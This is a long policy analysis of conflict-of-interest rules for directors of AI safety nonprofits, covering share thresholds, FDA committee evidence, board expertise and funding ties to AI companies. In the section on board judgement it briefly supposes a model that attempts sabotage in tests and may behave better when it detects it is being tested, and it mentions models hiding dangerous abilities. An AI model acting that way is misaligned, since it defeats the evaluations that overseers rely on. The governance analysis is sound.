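How to count pledged shares is a separate question from whether the pledge removes the conflict. Suppose Ruth has made a binding pledge to donate 80% of her shares, leaving her $240,000 worth. That is 8% of her full $3 million net worth, so she passes a 10% limit. But the $960,000 she has pledged isn't really part of her wealth either. If she also subtracts it from her net worth, the total falls to $2.04 million and the ratio rises to 11.8%, so she fails. The simplest rule is to count pledged shares in full until the charity owns them.

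This will come up often, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion meant for philanthropy, according to an estimate quoted in The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Anthropic has already spent $2 billion matching shares that its employees donated in August 2026, according to Protos.

People also "pledge" shares in another sense, as security for a loan. If Ruth borrowed $600,000 against her shares and spent it, her net worth would fall to $2.4 million, but she would still bear the whole loss if the shares fell. Her ratio would be 50%. Subtracting the loan from the value of the shares would give 25%, which understates her exposure by half.

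#### A spouse's holdings

The federal rules add together the shares of an employee, their spouse and their minor children. In one of the regulation's examples, an employee and his spouse each own $8,000 of a company's stock. Each holding is under the $15,000 threshold, but the $16,000 total is over it. MIT also counts shares held by domestic partners.

If the ratio counts a household's AI shares, it has to count the household's total wealth too. If a director has $1 million and no AI shares, and his wife has $3 million, half of it in a frontier AI company, the couple's ratio is 37.5%. Dividing her shares by his wealth alone would give a meaningless 150%. But counting the whole household can hide a conflict. A director with a net worth of $1 million, including $150,000 in AI shares, is at 15%. If she marries someone with $4 million and no AI shares, the couple is at 3%, although she may keep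 her money separate and care about her shares as much as before. A cautious rule would calculate both the director's own ratio and the household's, and apply the limit to the higher one.

#### Index funds, AI funds and venture funds

Almost anyone with a pension invested in shares now has some money in AI companies. The Korea Times reported an estimate that funds tracking stock indexes would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026. If a director kept her entire wealth of $1 million in a fund that had 3% of its money in Anthropic, her indirect stake would be $30,000. That is twice the federal limit for direct holdings but only 3% of her wealth. If the rule also counted Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Nvidia, and these made up another 20% of the fund, her stake would be 23% of her wealth, as it would for anyone else who kept all their wealth in the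 fund.

Most conflict rules exempt broad funds. Federal employees may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund, but the exemption for funds that concentrate on one industry stops at $50,000 across all affected funds in that industry. Some agencies had asked for an unlimited exemption for these funds. The Office of Government Ethics' *Proposed Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2000) rejected this because an employee might help write a rule that changed the outlook for the whole industry. An AI fund poses the same problem for a board that is deciding whether to call for mandatory testing.

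A venture fund can give a director a large indirect stake in an AI company. Someone with $500,000 in a fund that has 40% of its money in one AI company has $200,000 at stake in that company, and usually can't leave the fund early. They may not know the fund's current holdings either. A nonprofit could ask the fund's manager once a year how much of the fund is invested in AI companies, and count the director's share of that amount toward the threshold.

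#### Nvidia and other suppliers

Nvidia isn't a frontier AI company under the definition used here, but it sells chips to those companies and has invested in two of them. It committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, and Amazon committed $50 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Nvidia was also one of the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing.

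If a director owns Nvidia stock, the conflict of interest comes much more from Nvidia's sales than from its investments in AI companies. Nvidia is worth more than $1 trillion, so its $30 billion commitment to OpenAI was less than 3% of its value, and counting only its investments would make the conflict look tiny. But Anthropic alone has agreed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing from partners including Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times, and much of the industry's computing runs on Nvidia's chips. A law that slowed AI development could therefore hurt Nvidia's shareholders as badly as OpenAI's, though a critical report about one OpenAI model would barely affect Nvidia's shareholders.

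Alphabet counts as a frontier AI company because it owns Google DeepMind, but much of its value comes from search and advertising, and no formula cleanly separates that value from the value of its AI work. A nonprofit can publish a list of companies whose shares count in full toward the threshold, put their suppliers on a second list that requires only disclosure, and review both lists every year.

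### Who checks

A director has to do the first calculation, because nobody else knows what they own. A rough estimate is enough for most directors. Someone with $20,000 in shares and a paid-off house worth about $400,000, for example, is well under the 10% threshold. Only directors near the threshold need a careful valuation. They could show their records to an outside accountant, who would tell the board only whether they pass, so the other directors wouldn't learn their total wealth.

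Rechecking once a year is common. MIT requires researchers to update their disclosures at least every 12 months and to report new interests within about 90 days, or 30 days for those with US health funding. That schedule suits a researcher who buys shares in a drug company, but not a director whose holding can rise fivefold between two declarations. For listed shares, a better trigger is a share price, which the nonprofit can calculate when the director joins. A director whose shares start at 8% of their net worth would have to recheck if the price rises by 28%, and one who starts at 5% would have to recheck if it slightly more than doubles. For private shares, the trigger could be a new funding round or an offer to buy employees' shares.

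The federal rule starts to apply when an employee *knows* that their shares have passed the limit. This is fair to someone who hasn't checked the value of their shares, but it also discourages checking. A trigger based on the share price removes most of the excuse for not knowing.

Someone also has to act on the answer. At MIT, an official decides whether an interest relates to the person's research, a committee recommends whether the institute can manage the conflict, and the vice president for research makes the final decision. A small nonprofit has no such committee, but it could follow Brookings, where a vice president and the general counsel's office normally give approval. The president steps in if one of them has the conflict, and the board's chair decides if the president has one. A safety nonprofit would also need someone to decide when the chair owns AI shares.

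### Leaving out the number

Many rules use words such as "substantial" or "significant" instead of a figure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to list its shares, describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". The phrase doesn't specify a figure or which companies' shares count.

A board that bars anyone with "substantial" holdings can easily decide whether Ruth's 40% of net worth qualifies, but 12% would be harder to judge. It must also decide whether to count options, whose valuation of the shares to use, and whether to include her husband's finances. If the rule sets a number, the board settles these questions before it knows who the candidates are. Without a number, it could admit a popular candidate at 15% and reject an abrasive one at 8% without breaking the rule.

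Discretion helps when the number gives a silly result, as it does for the indebted engineer with $20,000 in shares, or for a director who has nearly $20 million in AI shares but passes at 9.9% because he is worth $200 million. US federal law combines fixed limits with discretion. A federal employee whose holding is above the limits can ask for an individual waiver, and officials may consider the value of the holding relative to the person's assets, among other factors. This is close to a net-worth test, but the regulation sets no percentage. A nonprofit could similarly treat 10% as a presumption and publish its reasons for any exception.

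### Limits in other fields

Other institutions have set numerical limits for decades. Most of these limits trigger disclosure or recusal rather than exclusion, so a safety nonprofit that copied a figure into an eligibility rule would be attaching a much harsher consequence to it.

For matters involving specific parties, such as a contract, the US government's $15,000 limit applies to the combined value of the family's shares in all the affected companies. The limit is $25,000 when some of those companies aren't parties. In the regulation's example, a member of a Food and Drug Administration committee owns $20,000 of shares in a drug maker whose only competitor is seeking approval for a rival drug, and may take part in the review. By that standard, a person with $20,000 of Anthropic shares could review an OpenAI model. For general matters, such as writing regulations, the limits are $25,000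 in any one company and $50,000 in total.

These exemptions cover only publicly traded shares. An employee with $14,000 of Anthropic stock has been able to use them since the company listed, but one with $1,000 of OpenAI stock can't. The distinction makes some sense, because private shares are harder to sell and value. But it also means that a small shareholder can stop having a legal conflict of interest when the company lists, even though they own the same shares.

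The Office of Government Ethics explained in 2000 why it wanted to raise the limit from $5,000 to $15,000. Share prices had risen, a federal employee's actions were still unlikely to produce large gains on so small a holding in a listed company, $15,000 matched a box on the financial disclosure form, and many agencies supported the change. The office didn't cite any study of how holdings affect judgment. Its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) adopted the figure, along with the $50,000 limit on industry funds, which the office chose partly to match the existing limit for general matters. The office used its own judgment to decide which interests met the legal test of being too "remote or inconsequential" to matter.

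The $15,000 limit hasn't changed since, so inflation has made it stricter. US rules on which clients may pay investment advisers performance fees handle this better because they adjust their dollar limits using a price index (Federal Register notice, 2026).

Health researchers funded by the US Public Health Service face a lower threshold. They must disclose shares in a listed company if the shares, plus any payments from the company over the past year, are worth more than $5,000. They must also disclose equity of any value in a private company. Their institution then decides whether the interest could affect the research and, if so, how to manage it. The government lowered the figure from $10,000 in 2011, partly because of growing concern about researchers' ties to industry, but that concern doesn't explain why $5,000 is the right figure.

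MIT applies its own limits to research in general. A researcher must disclose more than $5,000 of shares in a listed company that sponsors their work, or more than $100,000 in one whose business relates to it. MIT too requires disclosure of any stake in a private company. A researcher with $90,000 of Anthropic shares and no sponsorship from the company would have had to disclose them in October 2026 but not in December, unless another funder's rule was stricter. MIT also forbids researchers to take sponsorship from a private company in which they have a significant interest, or to run studies on human subjects that could affect such a company's finances.

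US auditors have the strictest limit. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm isn't independent of a client if anyone on the audit team, or a member of their immediate family, has any direct investment in that client, even one share. The rule also counts some indirect investments as direct, including a stake through an undiversified fund that has at least 20% of its money in the client. The same test would be useful for venture funds with large AI holdings. Setting the limit at zero requires no evidence about how much money causes bias, because it rests on the idea that auditors should have no stake at all and can easily invest elsewhere.

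Stock exchanges take nearly the opposite view of company directors. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director isn't independent if they received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company, apart from board fees, in any 12 months of the past three years. But owning even a large number of the company's shares doesn't by itself prevent independence, because the exchange wants directors to be independent of management, and a director with shares has good reason to stop managers from wasting shareholders' money. Like the federal figure, the $120,000 limit was partly borrowed from elsewhere, since the exchange raised it from $100,000 in 2008 to match a disclosure rule for companies. A safety nonprofit that required "independent" directors and used the exchange's definition would let Ruth serve.

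Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to the kind of rule a safety nonprofit might want. It sets up a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose AI models and requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Each expert must also publish a declaration of interests. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit on shareholdings, so officials have to decide whether an expert with $10,000 of Alphabet shares is independent of Google.

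| Who is covered | Limit on shares | What exceeding it triggers | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees | $15,000 to $50,000, depending on the matter | Recusal, sale or a waiver | Share prices, a disclosure form and agencies' support |
| US-funded health researchers | $5,000 if listed, zero if private | Disclosure and review | Tightened over concern about industry ties |
| US audit teams | Zero for direct investments | The firm can't act as auditor | Principle that auditors have no stake |
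| New York Stock Exchange directors | None | Nothing | Shares align directors with shareholders |
| EU scientific panel | No figure | Ineligibility if not independent | Not applicable |
| Transformer staff | Zero for individual stocks and AI funds | Breach of staff policy | None published |

Transformer avoids most of the problems in this section by barring its staff from owning any AI shares, so changes in share prices can't push anyone over a limit. Staff may own broad index funds, so the ban doesn't stop them from saving for retirement. Securities and Exchange Commission employees have been under a comparable ban on certain industry funds since 2024, according to the Office of Government Ethics.

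Even a zero limit must define which companies and people it covers. Transformer's ban covers companies it reports on, and a publication about AI could easily report on Nvidia, a power company or a bank. Its freelancers don't have to sell anything, but they must tell their editor about potential conflicts, and the editor may add a disclosure to the article. A nonprofit could similarly apply its ban to directors, who serve for years and vote on everything, and require only disclosure from an outside expert it consults about one test.

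## What the rules do to technical expertise on the board

A rule that bars Ruth and Tom removes the two directors who know most about how frontier AI companies build their models. How much their absence matters depends on which decisions need their knowledge and whether the board can get it from someone else.

### Which decisions need technical knowledge

Most board decisions don't require technical expertise. In the earlier example, 30 of the board's 40 yearly decisions concerned the nonprofit's own affairs. An accountant is more useful than an AI researcher when the auditors query the accounts, and so is a lawyer when a company offers access to a model under a confidentiality agreement that would let the company delay publication.

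Technical knowledge matters more when the board sets the direction of research. If the chief executive wants to spend half of next year's budget on finding out whether models can hide dangerous abilities, the directors need some idea of whether the method could work and whether next year's models will make it obsolete. They also need technical knowledge to judge how much a publication would help an attacker, which a lawyer advising on liability can't tell them. A report that explains exactly how the staff got round a model's safeguards could help other people do the same, but outsiders can't check the work without those details.

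The board also has to judge what its chief executive says. Suppose she reports that a model attempted sabotage in only 2 of 500 tests. Someone who has run such tests would ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested, since it might then have behaved better than usual. A director without that background might not think to ask, and so wouldn't raise the question with an outside adviser either.

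Suppose five directors without technical training must decide whether a disputed test was sound. If each has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right 68% of the time. Replacing one of them with an expert who is right 80% of the time raises this to 75%. If owning shares in the company lowers the expert's accuracy to 65%, the majority is right 70% of the time, still slightly better than with no expert. But if the other four follow her, the board is right only 65% of the time. Unlike the other directors' mistakes, hers would also tend to favour the company. A conflicted expert is therefore useful only if the other directors keep judging for themselves, and this is hardest on the technical questions where they most need her help.

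### Where the knowledge is

Frontier AI companies keep their unreleased models, training methods and many internal test results private, so their employees have the most current knowledge. Next are people who left recently, who often still own equity. A strict eligibility rule excludes all current employees and many of these former employees.

The companies also recruit from the places where a nonprofit might otherwise look for directors. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both left Open Philanthropy and now work at Anthropic. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. Whatever the motive, each such move can remove someone who would have been eligible under a strict rule. Some people move the other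 way, as Miles Brundage did when he left OpenAI and later co-founded AVERI. These few prominent examples don't show what share of qualified candidates a rule would exclude.

### Votes on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem for decades. It asks committees of outside scientists for advice on drugs, including whether to approve them, and many of those scientists have financial ties to drug companies.

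Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings that 16 of these committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict. Recusals occurred in about 1% of committee members' appearances.

To see whether conflicts affected votes, Lurie and colleagues took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific drugs. They dropped the unanimous votes and the meetings without conflicts, which left 23 meetings. People with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as people without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 unconflicted voters favoured a drug, about 66 of 100 conflicted voters would.

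The link was clearest for ties to competitors, with a ratio of 1.20, even though competitors would normally lose from an approval. As a check, Lurie and colleagues simulated 100,000 sets of votes in which members with these ties voted like their unconflicted colleagues at the same meeting. The simulations predicted about 30 votes for the drugs, and the members actually cast 36. For ties to the drug's own maker, the ratio was 0.74, but only 11 meetings qualified and the result was compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction.

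Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of general sympathy for the industry. If the same is true of AI companies, Ruth's years as an employee could matter more than her shares, and selling the shares wouldn't change her outlook.

Leaving out everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result. A co-author of the study called the relationship "small" in testimony to the FDA for a consumer group (CSPI 2024). At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the study period, however, the committee would have recommended taking two of the drugs off the market if the conflicted voters had been left out. People who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for people without conflicts.

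Pham-Kanter's larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. It compared the odds of a vote for the sponsor, the company seeking approval. The odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote.

| Member's financial ties | Odds compared with no ties | Chance of a yes, if a member with no ties has a 50% chance |
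|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Kanter later put the overall difference at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC. The difference for advisory board members is striking, but companies may invite scientists who already like their drugs, so serving on the boards may not have caused all of it.

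These findings apply only partly to a safety nonprofit, because the FDA had already excluded the people with the largest stakes. At the time of the 2006 study, it automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, or with investments above 15% of their net worth. This is an example of a net-worth threshold in use, though it applied to particular meetings rather than to committee membership. Ruth, at 40%, would have been well over the limit, and a small effect among people under it is weak evidence of what someone in her position would do.

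The FDA's committees are also bigger. The typical meeting had nine committee members and four voting consultants. If each of those 13 people is equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote decides the result 23% of the time, compared with 37.5% on a board of five.

Pham-Kanter's more reassuring result, for people with ties to several companies, may not apply either, because those votes each concerned one company's product. A director with shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has little reason to favour one of them, but would have a reason to oppose mandatory testing for all three.

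### What it costs to exclude experts

Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting about the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, that no cardiologist attended, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. A safety nonprofit could have the same problem if its only director who understood model testing had to leave before a vote on a test.

The FDA paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to study whether the advisory committee members with the most expertise also had the most financial conflicts. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) concluded that standing members with more expertise were more likely to have received waivers for financial conflicts, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*. The conflicts were often modest,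 with a median interest of $14,500 among members with waivers, as FDAnews reported in *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*.

Ackerley and colleagues thought that committees with no conflicts might be impossible to assemble, and that trying would add cost and delay. Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA's commissioner that he could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007). Lurie and colleagues had found that 7 of the 16 committees had conflict rates at or below 20%.

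Before the study was finished, Congress had already passed a stricter law. The law, passed in September 2007, capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and a 2012 law removed the cap. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites two studies in which researchers linked a fall in waivers to the cap. As many as 24% of committee seats were empty in the 2012 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, which would be about one seat on a board of five. The cap may have contributed to the vacancies, but the figures don't establish this or show whether the committees gave worse advice.

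The supply of experts without conflicts of interest seems to vary by field. For 17 meetings on opioids and other pain drugs between 2018 and 2025, GAO counted 15 recusals out of 496 invitations, or 3%, and one waiver. The FDA gave that waiver to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. Over much the same period, the FDA's cancer drugs committee needed 24 waivers.

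Frontier AI may be more like the cancer committee, because so few companies do the work. But a nonprofit needs only one or two technical directors, whereas the FDA has more than 30 committees to fill. A nonprofit can also search more widely. In an earlier review, FDA staff and former committee members told GAO that the agency and the drug industry wanted the same leading experts. FDA officials generally thought word of mouth was the best way to recruit, although it produced a limited number of names. If a nonprofit in Berkeley recruits the same way, many of the names it gets will probably be people at AI companies.

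### When outside directors help companies

Research on company boards is instead about whether outside directors can oversee a company's managers without knowing its business well. *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011), a review of two studies, reports that adding independent directors neither helps nor hurts a company's performance on average.

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010), one of the two papers, suggests that the average combines opposite effects. It studies a period between 1999 and 2003 when US law and stock exchange rules forced some companies to add independent directors, and it uses companies that already complied as a comparison. Without such a rule, it would be hard to tell whether new directors had changed a company's performance or the company had appointed them because its performance was changing.

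Duchin and colleagues also estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, using the number of analysts who forecast its earnings, how much the forecasts differed, and how inaccurate they were. The table gives Tung's summary of the changes associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors.

| Change from 2000 to 2005 | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
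|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Tung warns that analysts' forecasts are a rough guide to what directors know, because directors can see far more of a company than analysts can. Companies also influence the forecasts through the guidance they give.

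Outsiders who know the industry may not have the same difficulty. Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues (2012), in *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?*, looked up the employment histories of independent directors at about 1,500 large US companies from 2000 to 2008. Companies where a higher proportion of independent directors had worked in the industry tended to have a higher market value relative to book value and fewer corrections to their published accounts. Independent directors without that experience made no significant difference. The benefit appeared at companies that were hard to understand and at those that spent money on research, but not at simpler ones.

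Independent directors with industry experience also seem to monitor managers better. In *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015) found less manipulation of earnings at companies with such directors on the audit committee. Chief executives received less excess pay where more of these directors sat on the pay committee. In both this study and the one by Masulis and colleagues, well-run companies might have attracted better directors, though Masulis and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically.

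Shared experience can also make directors too comfortable with the people they oversee. In the other study Tung cites, Hwang and Kim examined links between chief executives and directors at 100 of the largest US companies, including shared military service, home region, academic discipline and industry. Chief executives earned about $3.3 million less, against an average of $12.8 million, when most directors were independent and had fewer than two of these links to them. Working in the same industry counted as a link, so industry experience that helps a director spot a bad explanation could also make them more willing to accept it.

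These percentages don't apply directly to a safety nonprofit, which has no share price and is small enough for directors to learn a lot about how it runs. But its research is hard to understand, which gives its chief executive the same advantage over directors who can't follow it.

The corporate studies support appointing someone with Ruth's experience in the industry and her independence from the organisation she oversees. They don't show whether it is safe for her to own shares in a company that the organisation assesses. A former Anthropic engineer with no shares would bring much the same experience.

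### How accounting bodies limit insiders

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, created the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Exactly two of the board's five members must be current or former certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they must not have practised as an accountant for at least five years before appointment. All five members work full-time, and none may take money from an accounting firm apart from fixed payments such as a pension.

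This arrangement ensures that someone on the board understands auditing and that people from outside the profession always have a majority. A safety nonprofit could similarly reserve one or two of its five seats for people who have worked at a frontier AI company and no longer own shares in one. Two people from the same company might still vote together, so the nonprofit could require them to come from different companies.

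The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes the accounting rules for US companies, instead requires its seven members to work full-time and cut ties with their previous employers. Members of its predecessor, the Accounting Principles Board, kept their jobs at accounting firms and companies, and critics doubted that they could vote against their employers' and clients' interests.

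Both bodies pay their members a full-time salary, funded mostly by fees that companies have to pay. A safety nonprofit usually asks its directors for a few unpaid days a year. Tom is unlikely to give up his job for that, so a rule requiring him to cut his ties would in practice keep him off the board.

### Ways to keep the knowledge without the conflict

Former employees who have sold their shares come closest to having Ruth's knowledge without her financial interest. Some former employees can't sell until the company allows it, and those who have sold may still have friends at the company or sympathize with it. But a board that wants one technical director could reasonably start its search with them.

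A cooling-off period would make former employees of frontier AI companies wait before joining the board. This gives loyalties time to fade and makes a quick return to the company less likely, but it doesn't address any shares they still hold. Such periods vary widely in other fields. The FDA's disclosure form covers consulting in the past 12 months, the New York Stock Exchange's rule covers directors' pay over the past three years, and the audit regulator's rule for a chair covers five years.

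Making former employees wait years to join the board loses more expertise in AI than in accounting, because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster. METR removed finding and fixing new security flaws from its list of things AI might eventually do because AI can now do it. If half of what an engineer knows about frontier models became outdated each year, an eighth would still be current after three years and about 3% after five. The true rate is unknown, and some knowledge lasts longer, such as how a company decides whether to release a model. But a five-year wait would defeat much of the purpose of appointing a technical director. A one-year wait would preserve more of that expertise, as would appointing the director immediately and having them recuse themselves from matters involving their former employer for a year or two.

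A cooling-off period covers only the time before someone joins the board. A director who hopes to work for an AI company afterwards may be reluctant to offend it. The nonprofit could ask directors to promise not to take such a job for a year after leaving the board, but California, where many of these organisations are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job.

Academics can judge whether a test was well designed, but few can see unreleased models or know what the companies have already tried. They may also have ties through their universities. Tung describes a lawsuit against directors of Oracle, which asked two Stanford professors to decide whether the case should continue. One of the accused directors was another Stanford professor, and two others had given or directed millions of dollars to the university. The court wasn't convinced that the two professors were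 impartial, even though stock exchange rules might have counted them as independent.

A nonprofit can consult people as unpaid advisers even if it wouldn't allow them to vote. The FDA does something similar with guest speakers, who can present at a meeting despite a conflict of interest, without a formal waiver, as long as they acknowledge the conflict. GAO counted 22 such speakers at the 17 meetings on pain drugs, of whom 15 made a statement about their financial interests. A nonprofit could likewise ask Tom to explain a technical point, but the directors would still have to know what to ask him. Making Ruth or Tom a board observer would help with that, since an observer hears the whole discussion, but it would also give them more influence over it.

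The nonprofit's staff probably know more about testing models than any director does. METR's website lists 25 people under "technical staff" alone. But staff have an interest in defending their own work, and the chief executive controls their pay and promotion. A board could meet the head of research twice a year without the chief executive present, much as a company's internal auditors report directly to its audit committee. If a test is disputed, the board could ask a researcher who didn't work on it to write a separate assessment.

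Most small nonprofits could probably replace most of the technical expertise they lose under a strict rule with a former employee who holds no shares and direct access to the staff. This would help less with questions about what a company is doing now, because only current employees know that, and they usually can't tell the board anyway.

### Paul Christiano's career under different rules

Whether a rule could keep an expert like Paul Christiano off a board depends on which roles it covers. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, when he left to work on AI safety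 for the US government. There he has worked on evaluating frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation while remaining a government adviser.

The table applies three possible rules to his jobs, as if a safety nonprofit had wanted him as a director at each stage. It leaves out any shares he may have owned because the announcements of his appointments don't mention them.

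| Stage | Bar on current employees | Bar on employees, plus a two-year cooling-off period | Bar on employees, trustees and directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 to 2021 | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| First two years after leaving OpenAI | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Anthropic trustee, until April 2024 | Allowed | Allowed once the two years had passed | Barred |
| US government, from April 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
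| OpenAI Foundation board, from September 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, if the rule covers a company's parent |

The cooling-off period would have kept Christiano (second row) off the board of ARC, the nonprofit he had just founded, during the years when his knowledge of OpenAI's methods was freshest. A new nonprofit might need an exception for its founder, or it could let the founder run the organisation without a vote on the board.

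As a trustee, he held no equity in Anthropic and wasn't an employee, so a rule on employees and shareholders wouldn't have applied to him. But the trustees had the power to choose some of the company's directors. In late 2023, he was a trustee while ARC was still turning its evaluations team into a separate organisation. If the third rule also had a two-year cooling-off period, his time as a trustee would have kept him off the nonprofit's board until April 2026, even though he had spent those two years in government.

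In government, he would have faced a stricter rule on shares than many nonprofits would apply. The federal exemptions for small holdings wouldn't have covered shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies were private when he started. Federal law also treats an organisation's financial interests as the employee's own if the employee is one of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, so joining its board created a conflict with his government work whether or not he had any shares himself.

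An eligibility rule that counted only jobs and personal shares would miss that conflict. Christiano could sit on the board of a nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models while serving on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. He would be exceptionally well qualified to judge the tests, but he would also be judging work that he helps to oversee. Even a rule that barred directors of frontier AI companies might not exclude him. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. To exclude him, the rule would have to cover board observers or directors of organisations that control an AI company.

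## Ties to AI companies that board rules do not reach

Even a rule wide enough to exclude Christiano would apply only to directors. Sceptics of such rules argue that a nonprofit whose directors own no shares in AI companies can still depend on those companies for money, models to test and its staff's next jobs.

Suppose Ruth and Tom's nonprofit replaces them with a retired judge and a professor of statistics. The company then hints that it won't share its next model if the assessment is published as drafted. Neither new director would gain or lose money, but losing access to the model would hurt the nonprofit, and the duty of loyalty requires them to take that harm seriously. The board could vote to soften the assessment without any director having a conflict of interest.

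How far this argument goes depends on the tie, because a nonprofit can refuse money much more easily than it can do without models.

### Donations, fees and free computing

Four nonprofits have drawn the line on money in different places.

| Organisation | Money from frontier AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses cash, uses free computing | Refuses |
| AVERI | Lists none, but companies have offered free computing | Accepts from non-executives |
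| FAR.AI | Accepts up to 10% of its revenue | No published rule as of March 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Charges market rates for evaluations | Not covered in its published norms |

METR reached its position in stages. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR refused money from executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that it was usually stricter in practice. METR now accepts no donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier company employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because rich donors often give through an account at another charity, which then sends the money on.

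METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research. But the policy can leave it with less money for hiring. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it can probably afford the policy now. A smaller nonprofit might have to either accept a gift from an engineer at an AI company or leave a position unfilled.

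The ban doesn't cover free use of AI models, which companies usually charge for by the token, a unit of text. Suppose a nonprofit has a cash income of $10 million, none of it from AI companies, but those companies give it tokens that would have cost $2 million. They then supply a sixth of its resources. Barnes listed free model access among METR's own conflicting incentives.

AVERI takes gifts from current and former employees who aren't executives. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage describes them as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and says they would love to see more accountability. An engineer who funds a campaign to audit her own employer is unlikely to press AVERI to be lenient with it. AVERI also has fewer opportunities to do favours for donors, because it promotes audits and plans to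 carry out only a few pilots itself. Brundage says no single donor provides most of its money. But excluding executives doesn't exclude everyone with a large stake, because an engineer who joined early may own far more equity than an executive who joined last year.

FAR.AI limits revenue from all for-profit AI developers combined to 10% of its total revenue, to keep its research free of financial conflicts. It charges them market rates where practical, so that its donors don't subsidise a private company's testing. The cap also covers money from charities acting on a developer's behalf. It isn't obvious whether that includes the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI rather than acting for it.

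Apollo Research wants testing to grow into an industry like older ones, where evaluators earn a fair fee. It asks for market rates until a better mechanism exists, and takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Unlike a general grant, which could buy goodwill, a fee pays for work described in a contract. The weakness of fees is that a company that dislikes one result can hire someone else next time. Apollo's published norms also don't limit how much of its revenue can come from a single company.

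If a company objected to an assessment, METR could lose tokens and access, and Apollo could also lose a fee. METR's policy therefore gives companies less power over the organization, but only because other donors fund its work.

### Money from AI shares

More and more of those donors' money may come from AI companies too. In March 2026, Transformer valued the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders at $37.8 billion. At the listing price in November, those pledges were worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many Anthropic employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

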